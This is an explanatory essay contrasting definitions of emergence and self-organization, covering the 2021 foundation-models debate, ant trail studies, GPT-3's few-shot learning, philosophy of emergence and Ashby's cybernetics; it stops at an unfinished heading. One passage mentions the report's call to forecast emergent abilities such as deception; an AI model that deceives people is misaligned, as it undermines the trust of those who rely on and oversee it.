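# Emergence and self-organization in AI research: what the terms mean and how they differ

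## What is the disagreement about, and what background does it need?

Emergence refers to properties or behaviour that a system has as a whole but its individual parts lack. Self-organization is a process in which a system gains and keeps structure without outside control. Both terms have a long history in the sciences, where writers often use them for the same things, such as a flock of birds or a trail of ants. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed them, especially "emergence", to describe large trained models that can do things no programmer wrote into them. They use "emergence" in different senses and disagree about whether it is a reason for concern.

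### The exchange of 2021

In August 2021, more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford University, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021). They used the term "foundation models" for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and they summed up the importance of these models in two words, emergence and homogenization. Homogenization is the reuse of the same few methods and models across many applications. Emergence, they wrote, means that "the behavior of a system is implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and they saw it as a source of both scientific excitement and anxiety about "unanticipated consequences".

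Bommasani and colleagues applied the word "emergence" to thirty years of AI research. With the machine learning of the 1990s, the way to perform a task emerged from examples; programmers previously had to specify it. With deep learning, from around 2010, the intermediate features that a system uses to make its predictions also emerged; experts had previously designed these by hand for images. With foundation models, whole functions emerged. Their example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. It has 175 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. A user can set GPT-3 a new task by describing it, or showing a few examples, in the text typed into the model. Bommasani and colleagues called this an emergent property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

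On 18 October 2021 the Stanford centre behind the report published a set of invited commentaries. In one, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted the report's definition and objected that it "better matches the definition of a self-organizing system". He added that self-organizing systems tend to produce emergent behaviour. He used "emergence" to mean that "qualitative changes in behavior arise from varying a quantitative parameter". His quotation of the report's definition ends with "unintended consequences", where the report's 2022 revision has "unanticipated". A consequence is unintended if nobody aimed at it and unanticipated if nobody foresaw it, and either can be true without the other.

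His simplest example is melting ice. A block of ice warmed from −5 °C to −1 °C is still solid, but a few degrees warmer it becomes a liquid that flows and takes the shape of its container. The water molecules are the same throughout, so a change in quantity, the temperature, has produced a difference in kind. Physicists call such a change a phase transition. Steinhardt associated phase transitions with emergence but did not make them part of its definition. He wrote that emergent behaviour often appears quickly at some threshold, but not always. The quantity can also be something other than temperature or model size, and he cited a case in which longer training was enough to bring out a new ability.

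The two definitions cover different cases. Suppose a spam filter has learned its rule from a few thousand sorted emails. Bommasani and colleagues would call its behaviour emergent because nobody wrote the rule. Steinhardt would call it emergent only if a change in some quantity, such as the number of emails, had produced a qualitative change. An electrical fuse meets only Steinhardt's definition. It melts and breaks the circuit when the current exceeds a certain limit, which is a qualitative change from varying a quantity, but an engineer designed it to do this.

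Stanford's Bommasani and Liang (2021) thanked Steinhardt and the other commentators in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, a response published the same day, but did not address the point. They again wrote of "surprising emergent capabilities", and they described foundation models as "bottom-up" because their structure "emerges from the data". The last phrase uses the word in its original sense.

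The disagreement was small. Steinhardt spent only a few sentences on the definition of emergence and did not define self-organization at all. His main complaint was that Bommasani and colleagues had identified the right themes in their report but had not followed them to their conclusions, which he thought included new risks that might arrive faster than institutions can react. They largely agreed even on this point, since the report had already raised the need to forecast emergent behaviours such as the ability to deceive, and it thanked Steinhardt for his feedback. Still, people who agree that emergence is worrying may have different risks in mind if they define it differently.

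### Two levels of description

Both definitions rely on describing the same system at two levels, the micro level of the parts and what each one does, and the macro level of the system as a whole. An ant trail shows the difference well because biologists have measured it at both levels.

Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, let colonies of ants into an empty arena and filmed them. At the macro level, the ants first spread out evenly from the entrance. Trails soon formed, and their number peaked after about half an hour. Some trails then faded while others grew stronger.

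At the micro level the researchers followed single ants through some 600,000 tracking events. An ant lays pheromone, a scent that other ants can detect, as it walks. The team could not see the scent, so they estimated it at each spot from the number of ants that had already passed there. They found that the amount of pheromone hardly affected an ant's speed but did affect its direction, and that what counted was the pheromone within about one centimetre in front of the ant. If *L* is the amount ahead on the left and *R* the amount ahead on the right, then, above the faintest concentrations, the average turn to the left is roughly

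turning angle = *c* × (*L* − *R*) / (*L* + *R*)

where *c* is a constant. An ant with 60 units on its left and 40 on its right turns by the same angle as one with 600 and 400, since the fraction is 0.2 in both cases.

This rule contains no term for a trail, and no ant needs information about the arena beyond the next centimetre. Trails form through positive feedback. A strip of ground that a few more ants happen to have crossed carries slightly more scent, so more ants turn towards it and add their own. When Perna and colleagues simulated ants that followed the measured rule, these also formed trails.

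One can also model the macro level directly. *Walk this way* (2024) pairs a model of individual ants moving on a grid with a single macroscopic equation that captures the grid model's basic structure and is easier to analyse. Both describe the same foraging, and which is more useful depends on the question.

It is not always easy to work out how individual behaviour produces group behaviour, as research on ants shows. In earlier experiments, a colony had to reach food over a bridge with two branches, and most of the traffic ended up on one of them. Modellers could reproduce this outcome by assuming that each ant responds disproportionately to pheromone, so that a branch with slightly more scent attracts far more than its share of ants. For years, researchers treated this assumption as a fact about ants. But the modellers had fitted it to the behaviour of the whole colony, and several different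 rules for individuals could have produced the same result. When Perna and colleagues measured single ants, they found a proportional response. They then showed mathematically that this proportional rule, combined with some random scatter in the direction each ant takes, produces the colony's steep response curve.

The ant literature also contains examples that fit each of the 2021 definitions. *Self-organized traffic via priority rules in leaf-cutting ants* describes the global pattern of collective movement as "not explicitly encoded but emerges" from many local interactions. This is very nearly the Stanford definition, and it appears in a paper about self-organization, as one would expect from Steinhardt's objection. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* instead describes how behaviour changes with the number of ants leaving the nest. When few ants leave, they choose between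 the branches of a bridge at random; as the flow increases, a trail forms to one food source. The paper compares this change to a phase transition, which fits Steinhardt's definition.

### Weights, loss and training

In a neural network the parts are numbers. The network has layers of simple units called neurons, which are loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. In a review of the field, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared the weights to knobs that set how the machine turns an input into an output. A network whose weights still have their random starting values produces meaningless output.

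Training is the process of setting the knobs. It needs a score of how wrong the network's output is, which researchers call the loss. For a language model such as GPT-3 one step goes roughly as follows. The network receives a stretch of text from the training data and gives a probability for every word that might come next. (In practice the units are often pieces of words.) The computer looks up the word that did come next and calculates the loss as minus the logarithm of the probability the network had given it. If that probability was 1 per cent, the loss is about 4.6; if it was 50 per cent, the loss is about 0.7. The computer then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

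new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The procedure then moves to the next stretch of text and repeats an enormous number of times. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, three of the people who did most to develop the method, called it very surprising that such a simple idea works so well with large amounts of data and computation.

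Engineers write the code that lays out the network, define the loss, set the rule for changing the weights, and choose the data, but they do not write the resulting behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an image model's first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and its deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects, without anyone having coded a definition of an edge or a face. Likewise, GPT-3's code has no section on translation. If the trained model can translate, that is because some settings of its 175 billion weights predict text better than others, and text on the internet includes translations.

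This makes a trained model unlike an ordinary program, in which a given feature is there because somebody put it there. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, cites his colleague Chris Olah in saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built" and that their internal mechanisms are "emergent" rather than directly designed. The Stanford sense of the word was thus still in use at a leading developer four years later. It is difficult to work out the mechanisms from the weights, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the company does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

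### Few-shot learning in GPT-3

The Stanford authors' example, which Steinhardt accepted as a case of emergence, is in-context learning, also called few-shot learning. Before GPT-3, the usual way to make a language model good at a particular task was to train it further on thousands of examples of that task, which changes its weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the weights unchanged. They put worked examples into the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, followed by one unfinished example, and let the model continue the text. With one worked example, this is called one-shot learning, and with only an instruction, zero-shot learning.

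In one test, Brown and colleagues inserted a random character after each letter of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the model had to recover the original, "succession". The full GPT-3 solved about 8 per cent of these with no examples, 45 per cent with one, and 67 per cent in the few-shot setting. Since it could rarely do the task from the instruction alone, they concluded that it seems to learn such tasks from the prompt. It almost always failed at reversing the letters of a word, however many examples it had.

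The claim that nobody specifically trained the model for this is fairly well supported. The loss rewarded only the prediction of text. For three-digit addition, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their test problems and found only 17. But they note that ordinary text sometimes contains runs of similar items, so a model that learns to predict text gets some practice at continuing a pattern.

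"Nor anticipated" is harder to defend. GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of the ability, scoring 4 per cent on one set of factual questions. Brown and colleagues noted that language models' loss had fallen smoothly as the models grew, and thought it "plausible" that in-context learning would also improve strongly. They trained GPT-3 to test that hypothesis, though they may not have foreseen how far the ability would go.

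The results also differ in shape, which matters for a definition based on qualitative change. On most of the word puzzles, performance rose smoothly with model size. In arithmetic, however, the second-largest model, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit additions right about half the time and three-digit additions less than 10 per cent of the time, while the full model scored 100 and 80 per cent. Steinhardt singled out arithmetic as the more striking case.

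### Three questions

The exchange raises three questions that are easy to confuse. One is what emergence means. The Stanford definition is about where a behaviour came from, so applying it requires knowing what the builders specified. Steinhardt's is about how a behaviour responds when a quantity changes. To apply it, one needs measurements at several values of that quantity and a way to decide when a difference of degree has become a difference in kind.

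Another question is whether emergence differs from self-organization. Steinhardt treats them as separate things that often occur together. For example, melting is emergent, but ice is not a self-organizing system in the way an economy is. If he is right, the Stanford authors gave a reasonable description but used the wrong name for it. Whether he is right depends on what self-organization requires, and in particular on whether a network can be said to organize itself when an outside procedure adjusts its weights, step by step, to lower a score that engineers chose.

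The remaining question is whether emergence is a reason for worry, and each definition gives a different reason why it might be. If emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified, then nobody can learn what a model will do by reading its code, even if the model never changes abruptly. If emergence means that behaviour can change in kind as a quantity grows, then tests on today's model may be a poor guide to a larger one, even if engineers understand today's model perfectly.

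## What does emergence mean in philosophy and the science of complex systems?

### Resultants and emergents

The technical use of the word "emergence" dates from 1875, when the English philosopher George Henry Lewes, in *Resultants and Emergents*, divided effects into two kinds. He called an effect a resultant if it is a sum or difference of its causes and each cause can be traced in it. For example, when two forces act on a body at once, it moves along the diagonal of the two paths it would have taken under each force alone. When causes of unlike kinds combine, he found that their separate contributions usually can't be traced in the effect. He called such effects emergents. Heat added to heat gives more heat, but heat added to different substances makes one expand, melts another and decomposes a third. Hydrogen and oxygen, both gases, combine to form water, which is like neither of them.

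Lewes made the label "emergent" depend on what people know. He hoped that a mathematical formula would one day express how hydrogen and oxygen become water, and wrote that "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". He also warned that a word such as "power" only appears to fill the gap in knowledge.

C. Lloyd Morgan, in *Emergence* (1921), credited Lewes with the term but traced the concept to John Stuart Mill's work on logic. Morgan belonged to a group of British philosophers who developed the concept into a stronger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes the most developed version, which C. D. Broad published in 1925. Broad held that the characteristic properties of a whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of its parts, in isolation or in other combinations, even though the parts and their arrangement completely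 determine those properties. Broad's emergents would therefore remain emergent however far chemistry advanced, whereas Lewes's water would stop being an emergent once chemists had the formula.

### More is different

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) avoided Broad's claim. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Chemistry obeys the laws of physics, but it is not "just applied" physics, because each level of size and complexity needs its own concepts. His best evidence was superconductivity, the ability of some cold materials to carry electricity without resistance. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did.

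Anderson's account of how new properties appear relies on symmetry. A system has a symmetry if it looks the same from different viewpoints. The laws that govern ordinary atoms, for example, are the same for a molecule and its mirror image. An ammonia molecule has the shape of a low pyramid, with three hydrogen atoms at the base and a nitrogen atom at the tip. Its mirror image has the tip on the other side. The nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens and back some 30 billion times a second, so the molecule does not stay in either shape. Only an equal mixture of the two shapes is stable, and that mixture has the same symmetry as the laws.

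Larger molecules flip more slowly or not at all. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape as ammonia but is twice as heavy, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and Anderson reported that nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips. Some crystals would take longer than the age of the universe to flip as a whole. The same symmetrical laws still apply, but the object is not symmetrical, which physicists call broken symmetry. Anderson described it in a column published by the American Institute of Physics (1991) as the ability of many simple objects together to abandon their own symmetry and that of the forces governing them.

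He called this a "shift from quantitative to qualitative differentiation", which is very close to Steinhardt's 2021 definition. That definition is harder to apply to the molecules than to melting ice, because flipping slows down from one molecule to the next and no particular number of atoms marks the point at which the symmetry breaks. Anderson wrote that phase transitions are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. A crystal has so many particles that the difference does not matter in practice, but a system of a few dozen or a few hundred parts may change in kind without any exact threshold.

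### Nominal and strong emergence

Philosophers have mostly asked how a property of a whole can depend on its parts yet be independent of them in some way. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Mark Bedau distinguished three answers, which he called nominal, weak and strong emergence.

A property is nominally emergent if it is of a kind that a whole can have and its parts cannot. For example, a cup of water can be fluid, but a single molecule cannot. This definition is easy to understand but very broad. The points that make up a circle have no shape, so being a circle is nominally emergent, even though anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can immediately work out that they form a circle. Bedau classed the circle as a resultant, as Lewes would have. The philosopher David Chalmers (1990) had already objected in *Thoughts on emergence*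 that if emergence means only that the parts lack the property, then even filing cabinets and decks of cards have many emergent properties.

Strong emergence is at the other extreme. In Bedau's version, a strongly emergent property depends on the parts but has causal powers that nothing about the parts can explain. In an earlier paper he had found this idea "uncomfortably like magic", and he noted that its defenders kept citing the same old papers on embryos and consciousness. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. The published wording, which Closer To Truth quotes, adds that the phenomenon must arise from that lower level. Without this condition, facts about an unrelated subject might qualify. Because only Bedau's version requires causal powers, a quality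 with no effects of its own could be strongly emergent for Chalmers but not for Bedau.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. By consciousness he means that it feels like something to be a given system. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what it is like to see red. If so, physics needs additional basic laws to connect brain states with experiences. He considers certain interpretations of quantum mechanics the next most likely place to find strong emergence, but leaves that open. Bedau allows that consciousness may be strongly emergent, but also that people may just not understand it yet.

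Consciousness aside, strong emergence has little bearing on AI. A computer's output follows from its program and its inputs, including any random numbers, and running the program is one way to deduce it. If a trained network's behaviour is emergent, it must be emergent in a weaker sense.

### What "only by simulation" means

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) proposed calling a state of a whole system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule that governs the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, "but only by simulation". Simulating a system means applying its rule to every part repeatedly until the moment of interest.

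His main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together in steps according to one rule. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Here is what happens to one pattern of five living cells, with `#` for a living cell and `.` for a dead one:

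```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the first step, the cell at the top dies because it has only one living neighbour, and the dead cell below the middle of the bottom row comes alive because it has three. At step 4 the original shape is back, one cell further down and one further to the right. The pattern, known as a glider, travels even though no cell moves and the rule contains nothing about movement.

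Since the rule is the same everywhere on the grid, the next four steps must repeat the first four. On an otherwise empty grid, the glider therefore moves *n* cells along the diagonal in 4*n* steps. We can divide a million by four to find that it will move 250,000 cells in a million steps, without working through each step. Bedau calls this a short-cut derivation, and because one exists, the path of a lone glider is not weakly emergent in his sense. Whether a random scatter of living cells will soon produce a glider is generally weakly emergent, because as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run the rule.

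The R pentomino, another pattern of five cells, shows how much work this can take. It grows irregularly, throws off gliders and leaves debris. Some patterns in the Game of Life grow forever, and nothing about the R pentomino's five cells indicates whether it is one of them. People found by running it that it settles down after 1,103 steps and that the remains fit into an area of 51 by 109 cells.

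Bedau does not attribute the need to simulate to human limitations. He imagines a calculator vastly faster than any person, which would get the answer almost instantly but would still have to go through the 1,103 steps. Weak emergence depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, not on whether anyone has found one. If someone later discovered a formula for the R pentomino, this would show that its fate had never been weakly emergent.

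This makes weak emergence an objective property, but one that is hard to establish. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino has no shortcut. No method can decide for every starting pattern in the Game of Life whether it will ever settle down, because one can build a working computer out of gliders and other patterns, and no method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop. This result leaves open whether any particular pattern has a shortcut, so Bedau relies on the fact that people have studied such patterns extensively without finding one. He also accepts that weak emergence comes in degrees, since some states can be derived without simulation, but only by a derivation too long for anyone to use.

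### Two meanings of "weak"

Chalmers cites Bedau's paper approvingly but defines "weak emergence" differently. For him, a phenomenon is weakly emergent if truths about it are "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain". He also uses the glider as his example. Someone who had read only the rule would hardly expect travelling patterns, although they follow from it. Bedau would not call the path of a lone glider weakly emergent, because it follows too easily from the rule.

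The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Bedau describes a variant of the rule in which cells come alive, and stay alive, only with exactly three living neighbours. Every starting pattern soon collapses into a few small, stable or blinking remnants. Anyone who has seen this several times will expect it, but the only way to find out exactly which remnants a given pattern will leave is to run it, so Bedau counts the outcome as weakly emergent.

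Bedau and Chalmers also differ on whether a phenomenon can be both weakly and strongly emergent. Bedau's definitions rule this out, because weakly emergent phenomena can be derived by simulation, while strongly emergent ones can't be derived at all. Chalmers expects strongly emergent phenomena to be weakly emergent as well, since a phenomenon that nobody can deduce will probably also be unexpected.

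Bedau defines emergence by which derivations exist, while Chalmers defines it by what observers expect. In his 1990 essay, Chalmers had already called emergence a "psychological property". He also gave a definition there that anticipates the Stanford report of 2021: emergence occurs when someone designs a system according to certain principles and interesting properties arise that were not among the designer's goals. One example was an operating system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users, although that number appears nowhere in its design. Conventional programs, he wrote, are systems where "you only get out what you put in", and his other example was the neural network, which people design only at a low level in the hope that more complex behaviour will follow.

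### Effective theories

A pattern that can be discovered only by simulation is not necessarily interesting. Bedau imagines a messy pattern in the Game of Life that happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders in a row. One could discover this only by running the pattern, and the only explanation is the separate history of each cell. He compares it with a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders regularly because of how it is built. One such gun fires every 46 steps, so a cell in the line of fire is repeatedly alive for four steps and then dead for 42, for as long as the gun fires. The gun explains this rhythm, while the accidental six have no comparable explanation. If the first six gliders were destroyed, the gun would send more, and a gun with a different arrangement of cells could produce the same stream. All this is consistent with the rule for single cells, since the gun consists only of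 cells that follow it.

Bedau calls cases like the gun robust. His everyday example is a traffic jam during a transport strike. Each driver is stuck behind particular cars, but everyone would still have been late with different cars on the road, because traffic density had passed a critical level. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Nora Berenstain argues that the definition should include a similar condition. In her view, emergence requires both the absence of a shortcut and compressibility, meaning that a description much shorter than a list of the parts can capture the states of the whole.

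Many scientists start by looking for a shorter description of a system. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) treats a coarse-graining that still predicts the system's behavior as the minimum sign of emergence. Coarse-graining replaces many detailed variables with a few summary ones, as when temperature replaces the speeds of countless molecules. Rules that predict what the system will do using only the summary variables form an effective theory. The paper points out that this is why engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics.

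Their main example is a fluid. A glass of water contains roughly 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, and a full description at the level of the parts would give the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics instead uses bulk properties such as density, pressure and the speed of the flow. For a liquid flowing slowly and steadily through a narrow round pipe, it gives

flow = π × *r*⁴ × Δ*p* / (8 × *η* × *L*)

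where the flow is the volume that passes each second, *r* is the radius of the pipe, *L* its length, Δ*p* the difference in pressure between its ends, and *η* the viscosity, or thickness, of the liquid. The molecules matter only through *η*. Two liquids with quite different molecules but the same viscosity will flow at the same rate, so anyone who wants to predict the flow can ignore everything else about the molecules.

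As long as the flow stays slow, doubling the pressure difference doubles the flow, and there is no threshold at which it changes in kind. The behaviour is also unsurprising, since engineers have relied on the formula for well over a century. The bulk behaviour is still emergent according to Krakauer and colleagues, who write that there is "no requirement for discontinuity". Their list of conditions that often accompany emergence includes abrupt changes such as phase transitions, but it does not require every condition to be met. The onset of turbulence in a fast flow is an example of an abrupt change, and the equations of fluid dynamics apply both before and after it.

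Ross McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a long review that covers fields from physics to sociology, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. This is close to nominal emergence. He finds that nobody has shown discontinuity, unpredictability or self-organization to be necessary or sufficient for emergence.

In *The Concept of Emergence in Complexity Science*, Christen and Franklin examine how complexity scientists use the term, partly through a survey at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. They conclude that emergence as these scientists understand it is compatible with most forms of reductionism. They also reject definitions based on surprise. They recount how Chris Langton, a pioneer of artificial life, felt the hairs on his neck stand up as he watched the Game of Life. Such feelings may point researchers towards something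 worth studying, but a definition based on them would depend on the peculiarities of human perception.

The effective-theory account and Bedau's weak emergence overlap but are not the same. The lone glider is not weakly emergent precisely because it has a very good effective theory, namely that it moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The accidental stream of six gliders is weakly emergent but has no effective theory. The effective-theory account also does not specify how much shorter a description must be or how well it must predict, though some researchers have proposed numerical measures for this.

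### Does the word explain anything?

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, argued against the concept of emergence in *The Futility of Emergence*. He took emergence to mean that high-level behaviour arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. He objected that this describes every phenomenon above the level of individual quarks, so calling a market crash emergent tells us almost nothing about it.

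He also complained that calling something "emergent" doesn't help predict how it will behave. People who learn that intelligence is "emergent" may feel they have been given an explanation, but they have no new expectations about how minds behave. As a test, he suggested deleting the word from a sentence to see whether anything is lost. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", and both sentences lead to the same expectations. He thought replacing "emergent" with "magical" would make no difference either.

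Yudkowsky objected to the noun "emergence" but accepted the verb in statements of the form "X emerges from Y", where Y is a specific, detailed model that people can judge on its merits. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged particles.

Lewes conceded that, strictly speaking, every real effect is an emergent, because nobody ever knows all the factors involved. Chalmers's deck-of-cards example also shows how broadly the term can apply.

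About ten years later, DragonGod, a user of the online forum LessWrong, defended the word in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*. DragonGod applied the deletion test to the sentence "The quicksort algorithm is a recursive algorithm". A recursive algorithm solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of that problem. A programmer could not write quicksort from the word "recursive" alone, but the word narrows the search, so deleting it loses information. In the same way, DragonGod argued, calling consciousness an emergent property of the brain implies that individual neurons are not conscious to any degree, and the claim would be false if they were. The definition also excludes properties such as mass and size, which the smallest particles already have.

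Another user, gjm, replied that the definition is still far too broad. Having mass may not be emergent, but having a mass of more than one kilogram is, because a brain has that property but none of its neurons do. Requiring a new kind of property would exclude such cases, but "new kind" is as unclear as "emergent". A third user suggested that a property is emergent if it makes no sense to ask whether the parts have it. As gjm pointed out, it makes perfect sense to ask whether a neuron is conscious, so this test could exclude consciousness, the standard example.

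I think gjm has the better of this exchange, because DragonGod was defending nominal emergence, the broadest kind.

A comment under the reply quotes Yudkowsky's 2009 complaint to another critic, the programmer Eric Raymond, that people who defend the word "emergence" give it "a different meaning every time". Raymond used it to mean that no account of intelligence could succeed if its only units were neurons and groups of neurons. DragonGod considered this the same as the definition in the reply, but Raymond's claim is much stronger. An account in terms of cells explains a glider completely, even though no single cell glides.

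In a 2025 LessWrong post responding to Yudkowsky's essay, the author agrees that people overuse the word "emergence" and proposes a narrower meaning. A system is emergent only if it is more intricately ordered than its parts and easier to understand through its function or overall pattern than through its components. Eyes, for example, have evolved independently more than 20 times from different materials, and it makes sense to call them all eyes because of what they do. The heat and noise of traffic do not count, because they add disorder. This definition does exclude some things, but its boundary is odd, because temperature is a standard example of a useful summary variable, and an effective theory can therefore treat heat as emergent where the post does not. Commenters also pressed the author to define "complex" and "aligned", and one remained unconvinced by the answers.

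Other comments defended Yudkowsky. One reader searched for "the power of emergence" and quickly found an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on the subject, called emergence "something magical". The reader argued that giving the old name a new definition does not answer the original criticism. The post's author replied that a vague term deserves a better definition and that Yudkowsky was wrong to write it off. These positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky was criticizing a habit of speech, which can persist after the term is well defined and is not evidence against the definition.

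Another comment recalled an old exchange in which a reader offered Yudkowsky superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence. He replied that non-superconductivity was emergent too, which was "the problem". Someone else objected that a non-superconducting object consists of smaller non-superconducting pieces, so nothing new appears. That objection holds if "non-superconductivity" means only the lack of superconductivity, which is not a new property, but not if it means ordinary conduction, which, like superconductivity, is absent at the lowest level.

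Yudkowsky's charge has two parts, that the word excludes nothing and that it predicts nothing, and the definitions fare differently on each.

| Definition | What it excludes | What a claim of emergence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Only the kinds of property that parts can have | That no part has the property |
| Weak, according to Bedau | Anything with a short derivation, such as a lone glider's path | That nobody will find a shortcut to simulation |
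| Weak, according to Chalmers | Anything people would expect from the lower-level principles | Nothing further about the system |
| Strong, according to Chalmers | Anything deducible from the lower level | That no explanation from the lower level alone will succeed |
| Effective theory | Anything without a shorter description that still predicts | Whatever the theory says its variables will do |

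The charge applies less to Bedau's weak emergence than it may seem to. Calling the R pentomino's behavior weakly emergent doesn't predict what it will do, but it does imply that researchers have to run the system to find out, because no formula will give them the answer. Finding such a formula would prove the claim wrong. Strong emergence also makes a definite claim, but it is the sense most open to Yudkowsky's complaint about mystery, since Bedau himself wrote that it "starts where scientific explanation ends".

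The effective-theory account does best, because it meets the condition that Yudkowsky set for the verb "emerge". Anyone who claims emergence in this sense has to name the variables and the rules, and others can then test them. The explanation comes from the theory, though, and the word "emergence" adds little to it. For example, knowing only that superconductivity is emergent would not have been enough for Brian Josephson to discover the effect named after him, in which the electron waves of superconductors interfere with one another. Anderson thought Josephson would probably not have discovered it without an understanding of broken symmetry in superconductors.

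## How does self-organization differ from emergence?

Most definitions of emergence compare a whole with its parts. Self-organization concerns how the whole became ordered, and whether anything outside it imposed that order. People tend to treat the words as synonyms because both questions often arise about the same system.

### Ashby and the word "self"

The idea of self-organization is older than the term. The statistician Cosma Shalizi traces it to René Descartes in *Self-Organization* (1997), a page of his online notebook. In 1637 Descartes imagined that God had created a chaos of matter and left it to the ordinary laws of nature, and described how it would arrange itself into planets and stars. The first sustained use of "self-organizing" in print was in 1947, by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

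Ashby defined a system's "organization" as the rule that determines its next state from its present state and any outside input. He called a system self-organizing if it changed this rule itself. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), he wanted to show that a machine could be strictly deterministic and still change its own organization. Shalizi's page on *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* adds that Ashby's 1947 paper shows only how the rule can appear to change, which happens when some of the machine's variables stay constant for a while and then jump to a new value.

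Fifteen years later, *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby, 1962) argued that no machine can change its own organization, and that it can only appear to. Suppose a machine holds a number and changes it once a second by the rule "add 3 if the number is below 10, otherwise subtract 7". Starting from 1, it produces 4, 7, 10 and then 3. Someone watching the number rise to 10 might think the rule was "add 3", and when it dropped to 3, they might think the machine had switched to a different rule. But the machine followed the same rule throughout, and the observer was wrong about what that rule was.

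Now suppose a person outside the machine flips a switch between adding and subtracting. This time the rule for the number does change, but the person changes it. If we counted the person and the switch as parts of a larger machine, that machine would again have a single rule, which it would not be changing.

Ashby did accept one sense of "self-organization". Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes him as calling a change from "parts separated to parts joined" perfectly straightforward. Crystal growth would be an example. He ruled out a machine that moves by itself from "a bad way of behaving to a good". A machine can seem to do this only when it is coupled to a second machine that makes the change.

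Ashby's own homeostat, a model of how an organism adapts, is built this way. As Jeffrey Goldstein explains in an introduction to Ashby's paper, the homeostat has a few essential variables that must stay within safe limits. If a change in its surroundings pushes one of them out of range, an upper level resets the connections of the lower level at random. If the new connections work, the homeostat survives. Someone who watched only the lower level would think it had reorganized itself, although the upper level had reset its connections.

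If Ashby is right, "self" refers to where we have drawn a system's boundary, not to a special power that some systems have. He wrote that for a system to be self-organizing, "the self must be enlarged" to include the outside agent. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, the physicist Heinz von Foerster had reached a similar view in *On Self-Organizing Systems and Their Environments* (1960), arguing that only organisms and their environments taken together organize themselves. *Digital Ecosystems* (2009) applies the same test to populations of evolving software agents and calls these populations self-organizing because it counts the processes that organize them as internal. Whether training counts as external control of a neural network also depends on where we draw the boundary.

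Ashby also held a much looser thesis, that every isolated deterministic system moves towards states of equilibrium and thereby selects some states over others. As *Complexity and Information* (2012) puts it, dynamical systems tend towards attractors, which are states or cycles that a system does not leave once it has entered them. We can then call such a system self-organizing simply by calling its attractors "organized". Shalizi considers the thesis overstated, because some chaotic systems pass through practically all their possible states and never settle. Even with these exceptions, almost every system is self-organizing in this loose sense, although none is in Ashby's strict sense.

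Later scientists have mostly used the word for something in between. Shalizi searched an index of doctoral dissertations for it and found four from before 1970 and 593 from 1991 to 2000. As the word spread, people came to use it for a system's order rather than its rule, and especially for patterns that form through local interactions. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* attributes this newer meaning to Ashby, but his definition of organization does not mention patterns or local interactions.

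### Two working definitions

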